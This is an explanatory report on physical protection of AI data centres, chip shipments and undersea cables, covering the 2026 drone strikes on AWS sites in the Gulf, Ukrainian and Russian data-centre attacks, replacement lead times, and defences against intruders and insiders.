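# Physical protection of AI data centres, chip shipments and network cables against attack

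## What has to be protected, and from whom

Physical protection of AI infrastructure means keeping data centres, the chips shipped to them and the cables between them usable when somebody tries to destroy, damage or steal them. It includes guards and fences, air defence, thick walls, spare parts, naval escorts and cable patrols. Companies do some of this work and governments do the rest.

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and in September and October Russia and Ukraine hit each other's data centres. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox calls 2026 the first year in which drone strikes on data centres became commonplace (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article). Most of the industry's security standards deal with keeping people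 out of the building, which does little to protect it from drones.

How much protection can achieve depends heavily on circumstances such as the number of sites a country has to guard and whether it is at war. A budget that is enough to guard five sites in peacetime may make little difference to the security of two hundred during a war.

### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of large buildings full of computers that train AI models or run them for users. The computers stand in server halls, in cabinets called racks. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. The equipment in these halls makes up most of a site's cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the total at $38 billion per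 gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land, power and cooling.

Duplicating a server hall therefore means buying most of another data centre. If a hall is knocked out, the operator of a chatbot or cloud service can shift users to any other site with free chips, but a training run that fills a whole campus can move only if an equally large campus is idle. Companies could split training between sites, but Epoch AI expects them mostly to keep it in one place for now, partly because links between sites add points of failure.

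Electricity reaches the halls from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (the breakers and switches) routes the power and cuts off faulty sections. A site with both a grid connection and its own power plant has some protection against losing either. But the International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. AI sites also need batteries, because their demand can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

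If the main supply fails, diesel generators take over. Sites have many of them (the plans for one data centre that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238), so losing a few matters little. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand but is sometimes far lower, which is increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. These are also rows of similar units, and losing some may force the operator to slow or switch off only part of the computing. A building management system controls the cooling and much of the power. Britain's National Protective Security Authority warns in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) that a disruption to this system alone could cause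 an outage. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power or cooling can stop a site even if its servers are intact.

Data enters and leaves a data centre through fibre-optic cables, which run through underground pits to a meet-me room, where the networks of different companies join. An operator can add redundancy by building a second entrance on another side of the site and leasing fibre along a separate route. Two cables in the same trench provide little redundancy, even if they belong to different companies, because the same damage can cut both.

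Hiding all this is close to impossible. Cooling units, generators and substations stand in the open, and researchers at Epoch AI use these features to find data centres in satellite images. The sites are also less remote than people often suppose. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of International Energy Agency slides (Kauf, 2026), counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Workers can commute that distance, but a short-range air defence battery in the city could not cover the site.

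### From the chip factory to the server hall

An AI chip typically starts as a design at a company such as Nvidia. A specialised manufacturer, most often TSMC in Taiwan, prints the design onto silicon wafers. Other factories, mainly in South Korea, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds the processor with data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Contract manufacturers mount these units on boards and assemble servers and racks. The servers and racks travel to the data centre mostly by air and road, because they are light for their price. Transformers, generators and other heavy equipment usually cross oceans by ship.

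Epoch AI assumes about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. During those months a buyer can spread the risk by splitting an order over several flights and warehouses. Chipmakers cannot spread production over more factories at short notice, so losing a shipment does more harm than its price suggests. Kauf lists memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks for new data centres, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. A buyer whose chips burn in a warehouse may have to wait behind other customers for replacements.

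Some buyers cannot simply order replacement chips and wait for delivery. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres that housed supercomputers with American-designed chips. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Russia will not easily replace the chips. Yandex is Russia's largest internet company, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

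### Land fibre, landing stations and undersea cables

From the meet-me room, data travels over city and long-distance fibre to other data centres and to users. Data for overseas users passes through a cable landing station, the building where an undersea cable comes ashore and joins the land network. The station also houses equipment that sends electric current down the cable to power the amplifiers on the seabed. The cable is a bundle of hair-thin glass fibres in a protective sheath, with steel armour in shallow water, where anchors and fishing gear do most of the damage.

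If a coast has many subsea cables, network operators reroute traffic around a break, and users may notice nothing. This backup is less reliable where most cables pass through one strait, as in the Red Sea, because a single incident can disable several at once. Landing stations create a similar risk when several cables share a building.

An AI company cannot serve foreign customers without undersea cables, though a training run inside one campus barely uses them. The cables can be very long, because the signal delay is small compared with the time a model takes to write its answer. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about four times that, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. An operator that loses a site in one country can therefore serve its users from another continent, provided that the cables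 still work. This means that dispersal, the spreading of computing capacity over many sites so that no single strike destroys much of it, depends on the cables more than one might expect.

### How long a replacement takes

The best available figures are lead times, the wait between order and delivery. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives them for the largest transformers, and Giga Energy, an equipment vendor with an interest in the matter, gives them for smaller ones and for switchgear. The newsletter piece *The IEA Weighs in* summarises the International Energy Agency's estimates for turbines and memory. Connect CRE reports the property firm JLL's average of 33 weeks for data-centre equipment in general. The entries for fibre, landing stations and undersea cables are rough peacetime orders of magnitude.

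| Part | Can the operator duplicate it? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | Only with free capacity at another site | About 3 months if chips are on sale; 1–2 years' wait for high-end memory (*The IEA Weighs in*) |
| Large power transformers | Yes, with a costly spare | 128 weeks on average in the US, 3–5 years for the biggest (The Next Web) |
| Smaller transformers | Yes | About 30 weeks, over 40 for data-centre types (Giga Energy) |
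| Switchgear | Yes, with parallel power lines | 44 weeks on average, 52–84 or more for data-centre types (Giga Energy) |
| On-site gas turbines | Yes, at high cost | About 5 years (*The IEA Weighs in*) |
| Generators and chillers | Yes, many similar units | Longer than the 33-week average (Connect CRE) |
| Fibre entrance | Yes, with a separate route | Days to weeks |
| Landing station | Partly, through other stations | Months |
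| Undersea cable | Yes, where other cables have room | Weeks, longer if repair ships cannot work |
| Whole site | Only with another site | 18 months for 50 megawatts (Connect CRE); about 2 years for a gigawatt campus (Epoch AI) |

Sources disagree on lead times for generator step-up transformers, which connect a power plant to the grid. Giga Energy gives 144 weeks, and ColoradoBiz gives more than 160 by early 2026. Either way, some of the slowest parts to replace belong to the cheaper third of the site. A large transformer can take longer to arrive than a 50-megawatt data centre takes to build, so builders order transformers well ahead.

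An operator with a damaged unit may not have to wait the full lead time for a replacement. It may repair the unit, borrow one from a site under construction or run at reduced power, and Connect CRE reports that some developers already hold six to twelve months of stock. The lead times are closer to a worst case for an owner with no spares and no help from government.

### Four kinds of attacker

Armed forces at war are the most powerful attackers. They have missiles, drones, aircraft and warships, and can strike repeatedly. Their aims vary. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that Russia justified a September strike on a Ukrainian data centre by claiming that Ukrainian military intelligence used it, while President Zelensky said the target was ordinary life. The strike cut off 100,000 households' connections. Both accounts could be true, as a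 data centre may serve soldiers and households from adjacent racks. Ukraine's October strikes on Yandex were retaliation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

States acting deniably want to do damage without starting a war. They use methods that could look accidental or be blamed on someone they hired, such as setting fire to a warehouse or having a merchant ship drag its anchor over a cable. This limits the force they can use, since a missile strike is hard to deny. The victim's difficulty is attribution, which means finding enough evidence of who carried out or ordered the attack to respond.

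Violent groups and individuals have fewer resources and often want publicity or revenge. Before 2026, operators planned data-centre security around these attackers. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that operators had long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, but that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

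Insiders are employees, contractors or builders who misuse the access their work gives them. They may steal, spy or sabotage for money, out of grievance or on behalf of a foreign state. Many people need to be checked. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes that workers on such projects come from several organisations. Fences don't stop someone with a pass, so the NPSA recommends different methods against forcible attacks, which should be delayed to give time for a response, and covert attacks, which call for controls close to whatever needs protecting.

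The categories of attacker overlap. A government can recruit a technician or pay a local gang, and what looks like vandalism may be the work of an intelligence service.

### The vocabulary of defence

**Active defence** means stopping an attacker or weapon before it reaches the target, by interception, jamming or armed response. One example is a gun that shoots down a drone two kilometres from the server halls.

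**Passive defence** means reducing the damage from an attack, by hardening, burial, concealment, dispersal, duplication or fast repair. Some Russian data centres have begun to strengthen the defences around their outdoor equipment, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026).

**Deterrence by denial** discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A saboteur may decide not to try if he expects the police to arrive before he gets through the second fence.

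**Deterrence by punishment** discourages an attack by threatening a damaging response. Iran's security chief made roughly this sort of threat in October 2026, when he warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. As this threat to data centres shows, deterrence can also work against their owners.

An **availability zone** is one or more data centres with separate power and networking, so that a cloud region can lose one zone and keep running. A bank that runs its payment system in two zones can keep taking payments when a flood closes one of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) places its zones up to about 100 kilometres apart, close enough to keep copies of data synchronised. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the shared disasters that the design should withstand: power and water failures, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods.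 These disasters are all local, whereas an enemy with enough drones can deliberately hit two zones on the same night.

### A simple measure of loss

To compare defences that work in such different ways, it helps to have one rough yardstick:

**Expected loss = chance of attack × chance that it succeeds × capacity lost × time to restore**

Suppose a hypothetical 400-megawatt site has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack succeeds half the time, and a successful attack removes 200 megawatts for six months. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 × 6 = 60 megawatt-months a year. Air defence that halves the attacker's chance of success reduces this to 30. Spare transformers that cut the repair time from six months to two reduce it to 20 without air defence. Using both reduces it to 10.

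Deterrence lowers the chance of an attack, active defence lowers the chance that it succeeds, and passive defence mostly reduces the capacity lost and the time needed to restore it. Because these factors are multiplied together, each measure is worth less once another is in place. For example, the spares save 40 megawatt-months at the undefended site but only 20 at the defended one, for the same price.

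How much capacity an attack destroys depends on whether one counts buildings, the equipment in them or the customers they serve. An attack may damage only part of a site. At Yandex's 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, several modules went out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Customers may also keep their service when a whole building is lost. When a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in September, only about 5% of customers were affected, Stokel-Walker reports, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

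The measure leaves out deaths and permanent data loss. The chance of attack, its first term, is usually a guess and can change suddenly. If war raises that chance from 10% to 60% at the hypothetical site, and repairs take a year because every damaged site is waiting for the same transformers, the expected loss rises from 60 megawatt-months to 720 with the same defences in place.

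## How an attack puts a data centre out of service

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated the next day with drones and missiles against the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states, and some of the drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (a company that rents out computing from very large data centres). Amazon posted frequent updates on the damage and repairs, so outsiders can trace most of the steps by which the strikes disrupted customers' apps.

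### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

AWS sells its cloud by region, and each region contains at least three availability zones. The UAE and Bahrain have one region each. AWS numbers the UAE zones 1 to 3.

At about 4:30 pm local time on Sunday 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in the UAE's zone 2 and started a fire, AWS reported that evening. Zone 3 began to fail at around ten the next morning. Three minutes earlier, AWS had started investigating errors in one of its Bahrain zones. Most news reports date all of this to 1 March, which was still the date on the American west coast. Early on 3 March, Gulf time, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The times for zone 3 and Bahrain come from AWS's fault notices, so the drones may have struck there somewhat earlier.

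Amazon reported damage to two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, counts three in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's count is more reliable, since Amazon runs the buildings and had no obvious reason to leave one out.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain facility because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on that claim. If the Guards were aiming at that building, they missed it, but the zone still lost power.

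Around 24 March, Amazon confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain and attributed it to drone activity, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. Despite that headline, a direct hit is unproven, because Amazon did not tell Reuters whether a drone had struck the facility or only landed nearby, according to BTW Media's *aws bahrain disruption after drone activity*. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM describes a second damaged site, which fits AWS's later statement that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones. That statement does not include the date of the damage or the weapon used.

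### How the damage spreads

An explosion first breaks whatever is nearest, such as roofs, walls, pipes and cables. AWS reported structural damage but did not list the parts affected. Even if the servers survive, engineers have to check that the building is safe before technicians can work in it. AWS gave staff safety as one reason repairs were slow.

Power usually fails next. A blast can cut a cable or wreck the switchgear, but in zone 2 firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the generators while they fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A site with hundreds of backup generators can still lose power this way, because supplying electricity to a burning building is dangerous.

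The water used to put out a fire in one hall can damage equipment that neither the blast nor the flames reached. AWS reported additional water damage at some of its sites. Wet servers can short-circuit when someone switches them on, so staff have to dry and test them first.

Restarting a site takes longer than reconnecting the power. The steps AWS listed were repairs to the buildings, cooling and power systems, coordination with the local authorities, and then a check of the stored data. Each step has to wait, at least in part, for the one before. For example, servers can't run for long without cooling, and staff can't check their disks without power.

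The outage spread from the failed zones to many other AWS services because they depend on the storage service S3 and the database DynamoDB, which had both faltered. Free Press Journal reports that more than 109 services in the UAE region were affected. They included Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and SageMaker, on which they train their own.

Companies that build their products on AWS were affected next. The software company Red Hat, which manages groups of servers there for its clients, reported in *AWS Outage* (2026) that the groups in the UAE region were degraded. The effects then reached the public. According to Tom's Hardware, disruptions were reported by the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and several large banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank.

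The disruption stayed in the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier AWS outages, in which software faults caused failures around the world. A software fault can spread to every place that runs the same software, whereas a drone damages one building and disrupts whatever depends on it.

### Why the spare zones were not enough

Availability zones are meant to cope with accidents. In a typical one, a storm in Sydney in June 2016 cut grid power to several AWS buildings at once. Each building had its own backup supply. AWS reported that the backup failed badly in one building and that the disruption stayed mostly within a single zone.

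This kind of protection relies on zones failing largely independently, so that losing one barely changes the chance of losing another. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that at least two zones go down in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, which is about 0.03%, or roughly once in 3,400 years.

Now suppose that the only danger is a war, which has a 2% chance of breaking out in a given year and would give the enemy a 50% chance of disabling each zone. The annual risk to any single zone is still 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. But if war breaks out, the chance of losing at least two of the three zones is 50%, so the annual chance of losing at least two is also 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. An operator who looked only at each zone's record would see no difference between the two situations, although losing at least two zones is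 over thirty times as likely in the second.

Losing two zones at once does more harm than losing them at separate times, partly because the spare capacity runs out. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, the other two must each carry half of it, so the operator needs 1.5 times the capacity its customers use. If the operator is to survive the loss of two zones, each zone must be able to carry all the work, which takes three times the capacity customers use. An operator with just enough equipment to survive one failure would therefore have to double it to guard against an event that looked extremely unlikely before 2026.

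AWS was already short of capacity about four and a half hours after the first strike, when it warned customers that demand in the two healthy UAE zones was slowing the start of new servers. Once zone 3 failed, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, although those already running in zone 1 were supposed to keep working. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon can lose one data centre with little trouble, but that losing several within a zone may leave too little capacity to do all the work.

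Stored data has a similar threshold. Suppose a storage system cuts each file into two halves, computes a third piece from them and keeps one piece in each of three zones. Any two pieces are enough to rebuild the file, so it is still readable if one zone fails. If two zones fail, only one piece is available, and the file is unreadable until one of those zones comes back.

Amazon's real scheme is more complex, but S3 behaved similarly. It worked normally after zone 2 lost power, as its designers intended, but had high failure rates when zone 3 went down too. By 3 March, AWS had changed the software so that customers could save new files and read them back. Access to many older files still depended on repairs to the buildings.

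Seventeen hours passed between the two zone failures in the UAE, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous and blames this for the failure of customers' recovery plans. Seventeen hours would have been enough for some customers to leave the region, but AWS spent most of that time treating the event as a local power problem. It advised customers to start replacement servers in another UAE zone or in another region. That advice is sensible after an accident, but after an attack, a customer who moved from zone 2 to zone 3 could lose the replacement servers as well.

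With two zones down, the website and command-line program that customers use to control their AWS servers also stopped working properly, just as AWS was urging customers to move their workloads. AWS restored part of the website late on 2 March and most of it by the next day.

### A recovery measured in months

AWS's updates show how far its expectations shifted:

| Date (2026) | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
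| 1 March | Recovery "several hours away" | No fault reported yet |
| 2 March | At least a day; customers should recover in other regions, ideally in Europe | At least a day |
| 3 March | "Prolonged" recovery; customers should move out now | "Prolonged" recovery; customers should move out now |
| 30 April | Unable to support customers reliably; several months | Unavailable; several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in zone 2 is unrecoverable; work on zones 1 and 3 continues | Data held only in the region is unrecoverable; next update in early 2027 |

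AWS's repair estimate of "at least a day" was true, but a customer who read it as "about a day" would have made bad decisions. AWS probably could not have given a more precise estimate on 2 March, because its staff had not yet been able to assess all the damage and the fighting continued. An operator whose site has just been bombed should perhaps treat the first repair estimate as a minimum and start moving work elsewhere at once.

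The drones did not hit zone 1 in the UAE, and on 3 March AWS described it as operating normally, apart from services that relied on the other two zones. By September AWS counted zone 1 among the affected zones, without giving a reason.

In the week of 30 April, Amazon's status page listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The drop from 109 in early March does not prove that two-thirds of the region had recovered, because the two counts may use different definitions and AWS urged customers on the same day to move everything they could still reach. It also suspended billing in both regions.

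In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a page that copies Amazon's status feed, still listed both regions as major outages. AWS was working to replace its damaged equipment in the UAE and had not announced a reopening date for either region. The UAE is considering a more dispersed layout for its largest planned AI campus.

### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

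The evidence for the March strikes in the Gulf is unusually strong, because the owner confirmed the damage and the attacker claimed responsibility. The evidence for the attacks in Ukraine and Russia is more mixed.

Russia and Ukraine both acknowledge the September strike that cut off 100,000 Ukrainian households, so there is little doubt that it happened. Outsiders can hardly check who used the building, though. The low figure for MiroHost's affected customers is less certain than the strike, because such figures normally come from the company, which has reason to reassure customers that their data is safe.

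The attacks on Yandex are better established than the damage they caused. The modules that went out of service in Kaluga may have lost their chips, which would be a lasting loss, or just their cooling, which might take only weeks to repair. Satellite images can show a burnt roof but rarely show whether the racks underneath are damaged, and Yandex has little reason to publish a list of its losses.

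### Buildings, data and services

A destroyed building, lost data and a failed service are separate losses, and an attack can cause one without the others. MiroHost lost its building but kept most of its customers online. In the Gulf, several apps came back within days, long before Amazon had repaired anything. EnterpriseAM, which hosted its website on AWS, moved the site to another region and restored the missing articles by hand from copies in its office.

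Data is lost for good if its only copy is destroyed, even if insurance or a government pays for a new building. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers in the Bahrain and UAE regions had moved before Amazon declared the losses permanent. Those who lost data had kept it only in Bahrain, or only in zone 2 in the UAE. Customers who relied on zone 2 alone had no protection even against an ordinary fire. Those who relied on Bahrain alone may have believed they were well protected, since their data could have been spread over several zones.

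DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports, citing AWS publications, that Bahrain had moved around 85% of its government data to the AWS region there. Whether the government lost any data depends on how much it had copied abroad in time.

The first zone in Bahrain failed on 2 March and the second in April, so customers had at least thirty days' warning, and AWS repeatedly urged them to leave. The time a customer needs to move depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection. Copying one petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about nine days at full speed, so a customer with ten petabytes would have needed about three months.

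Keeping a copy in another region from the start avoids this race. AWS leaves that decision to its customers, who may understandably skip it because the second copy costs money every month and some countries restrict sending certain data abroad. If a country has a strict rule of this kind and only one cloud region, its institutions have nowhere distant to put a backup. Such a rule protects data from foreign courts and spies, but it increases the damage an enemy's drones can do.

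Even if a service's data survives, somebody has to start its software on other servers, and users have to be able to reach those servers. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor who spoke to DefenseScoop, therefore distinguishes between attacks on computing capacity and attacks on the limited number of cable routes and landing points that carry traffic out of a region. Amazon's customers could move their services to Europe because the cables still worked.

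### Training runs and checkpoints

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months on thousands of chips. The latest values are held in the chips' memory, and a power cut erases them. To avoid starting again, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training. It contains the parameters, the running averages that the training method uses to calculate its next adjustments, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. Another set of chips can load the checkpoint and continue from there.

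Developers would save checkpoints even without the threat of attack, because some part of a group of thousands of chips fails quite often. Fast storage next to the chips suits this purpose, but a fire that destroys the chips can also destroy checkpoints in the same building. Protection against an attack requires a copy at a distant site, and after the experience in Bahrain, another zone of the same region does not seem distant enough.

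Copying a full checkpoint to a distant site is manageable. With common training methods, a checkpoint takes roughly 14 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry this in about nineteen minutes. The main drawback is that each additional copy gives a thief another place to steal the model from, so the distant site needs good security too.

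In an invented example, a developer is 60 days into a 90-day training run on a 300-megawatt campus when a missile strike destroys the campus. The developer has been sending a checkpoint to another country every six hours, so it loses at most six hours of work, but it still has 30 days of training left and nowhere to do it. If it takes ten days to find and set up 150 megawatts of similar chips elsewhere, the remaining work takes about 60 days at half the original speed. The model is then finished around day 130, about 40 days late.

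Without the distant checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat the whole run. This would take 180 days at the smaller site and make the model 160 days late. In this example, the checkpoints save about 120 days but require some storage and a fast connection.

The remaining delay of 40 days comes entirely from the shortage of chips, and more frequent checkpoints would barely shorten it. A developer that owns a second large campus could resume within days by interrupting other work there. A developer with all its chips in one place would have to rent capacity from competitors, which in a war may have lost data centres too.

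## Guarding a site against intruders and insiders

Outside war zones, data-centre operators are more likely to face intruders on foot or in cars, or employees and contractors with passes, than drones.

### Detection, delay and response

Security planners at nuclear plants and other critical sites treat an intrusion as a race between the intruder, who is trying to finish what he came to do, and the responders, who are trying to reach him first. The race starts when a sensor or guard detects him. Walls and locked doors rarely stop someone who has tools and plenty of time, so their main use is to slow him down. Detection helps only if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the responders need to arrive.

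Planners put sensors at the edge of the site and most of the barriers further in, so that the barriers delay intruders after an alarm has alerted the guards. An intruder who spends five minutes cutting through a fence without a sensor gives the guards no extra time. An alarm right next to the target may help the police make an arrest, but it usually comes too late to prevent the damage.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, teaches a standard formula for rating a site:

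**System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability that the responders then prevail**

Interruption means that responders reach the intruders before they finish. Whether the responders then win depends on each side's numbers, training and weapons.

Suppose a data centre has a fence alarm that detects 90% of intruders. Once past the fence, a saboteur needs one minute to cross the yard, two to force a door and one to wreck the equipment behind it, a remaining delay of four minutes. The guards take six minutes to respond, so they always arrive two minutes too late. The probability of interruption is therefore zero, and the guards' 80% chance of winning a confrontation doesn't help.

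| Version of the site | Delay after alarm | Response time | Interruption | Responders prevail | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 4 min | 6 min | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fence alarm improved to 99% | 4 min | 6 min | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second door that takes 3 minutes | 7 min | 6 min | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Small guard post on site | 4 min | 3 min | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Second door and improved alarm | 7 min | 6 min | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.79 |

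The better alarm helps only if the operator also buys the door. The guards on site arrive in time, but in this example they win only half their confrontations because there are fewer of them.

Real response times vary, so an operator who plans around the average can easily overrate a site's security. If the guards take four minutes in half of cases and eight in the rest, their average is still six, but the site with the second door now stops only 36% of intruders. It would need more than eight minutes of delay to get back to 72%.

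Alarms also help only if guards believe them. A fence sensor that wind and animals set off twenty times a day produces 73,000 false alarms in ten years, and perhaps one alarm for a real intruder. Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, relays customers' reports that AI video analysis has cut false alarms by as much as 90%, which would still leave 7,300. Dunton runs a security consultancy and wrote the paper for a trade association of security companies, so the improvement may well be smaller at most sites.

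### Who answers the alarm

American nuclear plants keep armed guards on site and test them with mock attacks. Security at data centres varies much more. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021), an Uptime Institute report, describes measures ranging from armed guards, razor wire and even moats to a single receptionist in the lobby.

Where the guards are unarmed, the response to an intruder depends on the local police. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece from October 2026, points out that a dispatcher will send whichever officer is available, and that this officer may never have heard of the site. It recommends settling in advance who can authorise emergency access. Any time the police spend waiting at a locked gate adds to the response time the operator assumed.

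Relative to the cost of the site, an armed force is much more expensive for a small operator than for a large one. One post staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness, so ten posts would cost $5 million a year at an assumed $100,000 per person. That annual cost is roughly 0.01% of the construction cost of a $38 billion gigawatt campus, but nearly 3% of that of a 5-megawatt site built at the same price per megawatt.

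Dunton reports that operators want fewer guards on site and are replacing fixed posts with cameras, robots and remote control rooms. This may well improve detection, but someone in a distant control room can't physically stop an intruder. Operators should therefore check that having fewer guards on site has not increased the time it takes a guard to reach an intruder.

Outdoor equipment is the hardest to protect with layers of barriers. An intruder must pass through several doors to reach the servers, but may face only a fence on the way to a transformer. Ascierto and Traver list concrete walls around cooling towers and electrical equipment among the more advanced measures, which suggests that many sites lack them. Some of this equipment also takes years to replace, so an operator could reasonably spend more on slowing intruders around the substation than around a hall of easily replaced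 office computers.

### Employees and contractors

An insider can defeat this system without hurrying. His pass opens the doors, the guards recognise him, and no alarm sounds until he does something wrong, by which time he may already be next to the target. The NPSA says the close-in controls it recommends against covert attacks can also help against insiders.

Employers first vet candidates by checking their identity, work history and criminal record, and sometimes their finances for sensitive jobs. These checks can reveal a false name or an old conviction but not a grievance that begins after the person is hired, so some employers repeat them. These employers also cancel passes on the day someone leaves.

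A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task, so that each can stop or report the other. The US armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. If one in a thousand employees would sabotage the site if they could, and 200 people can enter a critical room alone, the chance that at least one of them is a saboteur is about 18%. The chance that there are at least two is under 2%, and those two would also have to find each other and get onto the same shift to defeat the rule.

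This calculation assumes that one saboteur on the site doesn't make a second more likely, which is wrong if an intelligence service is recruiting there. The two-person rule also fails if the second person is looking at a phone or doesn't understand what the first is doing. It doubles the labour for each task, so operators can probably afford it only in a few places, such as the main switchgear and the controls of the building management system.

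Dividing access among employees is a less expensive way to limit the damage an insider can do. A technician who maintains one of two parallel power lines does not need a key to the other. An administrator who can delete a model's checkpoints on the campus should not be able to delete the distant copies, so that no single employee can remove both. The drawback is that the only person on duty in an emergency may lack the right key.

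Ascierto and Traver rate large cloud companies' sites as much better able to isolate risks than shared data centres, where many tenants and their visitors have legitimate reasons to enter. They list escorting visitors and suppliers among the basic precautions, and also suggest recording the serial numbers of computers that enter or leave. These records help against theft but do little against sabotage.

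Contractors are a particular problem for AI companies because the companies are building so fast. According to Dunton, operators often switch on one hall while heavy construction continues next door. Operators can escort a handful of visiting engineers, but hardly thousands of builders. Dunton recommends separate access zones, temporary cameras and a clear boundary between the live and unfinished parts. Searching each hall before it goes live would be a sensible addition, since its builders had months to hide something inside.

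RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one of the strictest designs, for sites that run finished AI models and need protection from the most capable states. It focuses mainly on theft and tampering rather than damage to the building. The report acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

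### Attacks and plots since 2013

The best-known American case is the April 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. At least one gunman fired a rifle from outside the wire fence, which did not delay the attack because bullets could pass through it. The shots disabled 17 transformers in about 20 minutes, and the attackers left before the police arrived. Repairs took almost a month and cost over $15 million, but grid operators rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout. Police have never announced an arrest.

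Later attackers have also mostly gone for the power supply:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Washington State | Intruders damaged four fenced substations; over 15,000 people lost power |
| September 2025 | Berlin | Arson on two pylons cut off about 50,000 customers |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Arson on power cables cut off 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, many for four days |
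| February 2026 | Near Las Vegas | A man drove a car into a substation; no significant damage or loss of service |
| June 2026 | Mesa, Arizona | Explosion at a substation that serves data centres; no power outage |

Attackers' motives differ widely. The two men charged in Washington State allegedly wanted to cut the power so they could burgle a business, according to ASIS International's *Substation Attacks Heighten Scrutiny for U.S. Electric Grid Risks*. The Volcano Group, a German anarchist network, cited AI's energy demand as one reason for its January attack in Berlin, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. In the Las Vegas case, the sheriff said the driver's exact motive was unclear, according to iHeart's *Man Crashed Into Power Substation Near Las Vegas In Suspected Terror Attack* (2026).

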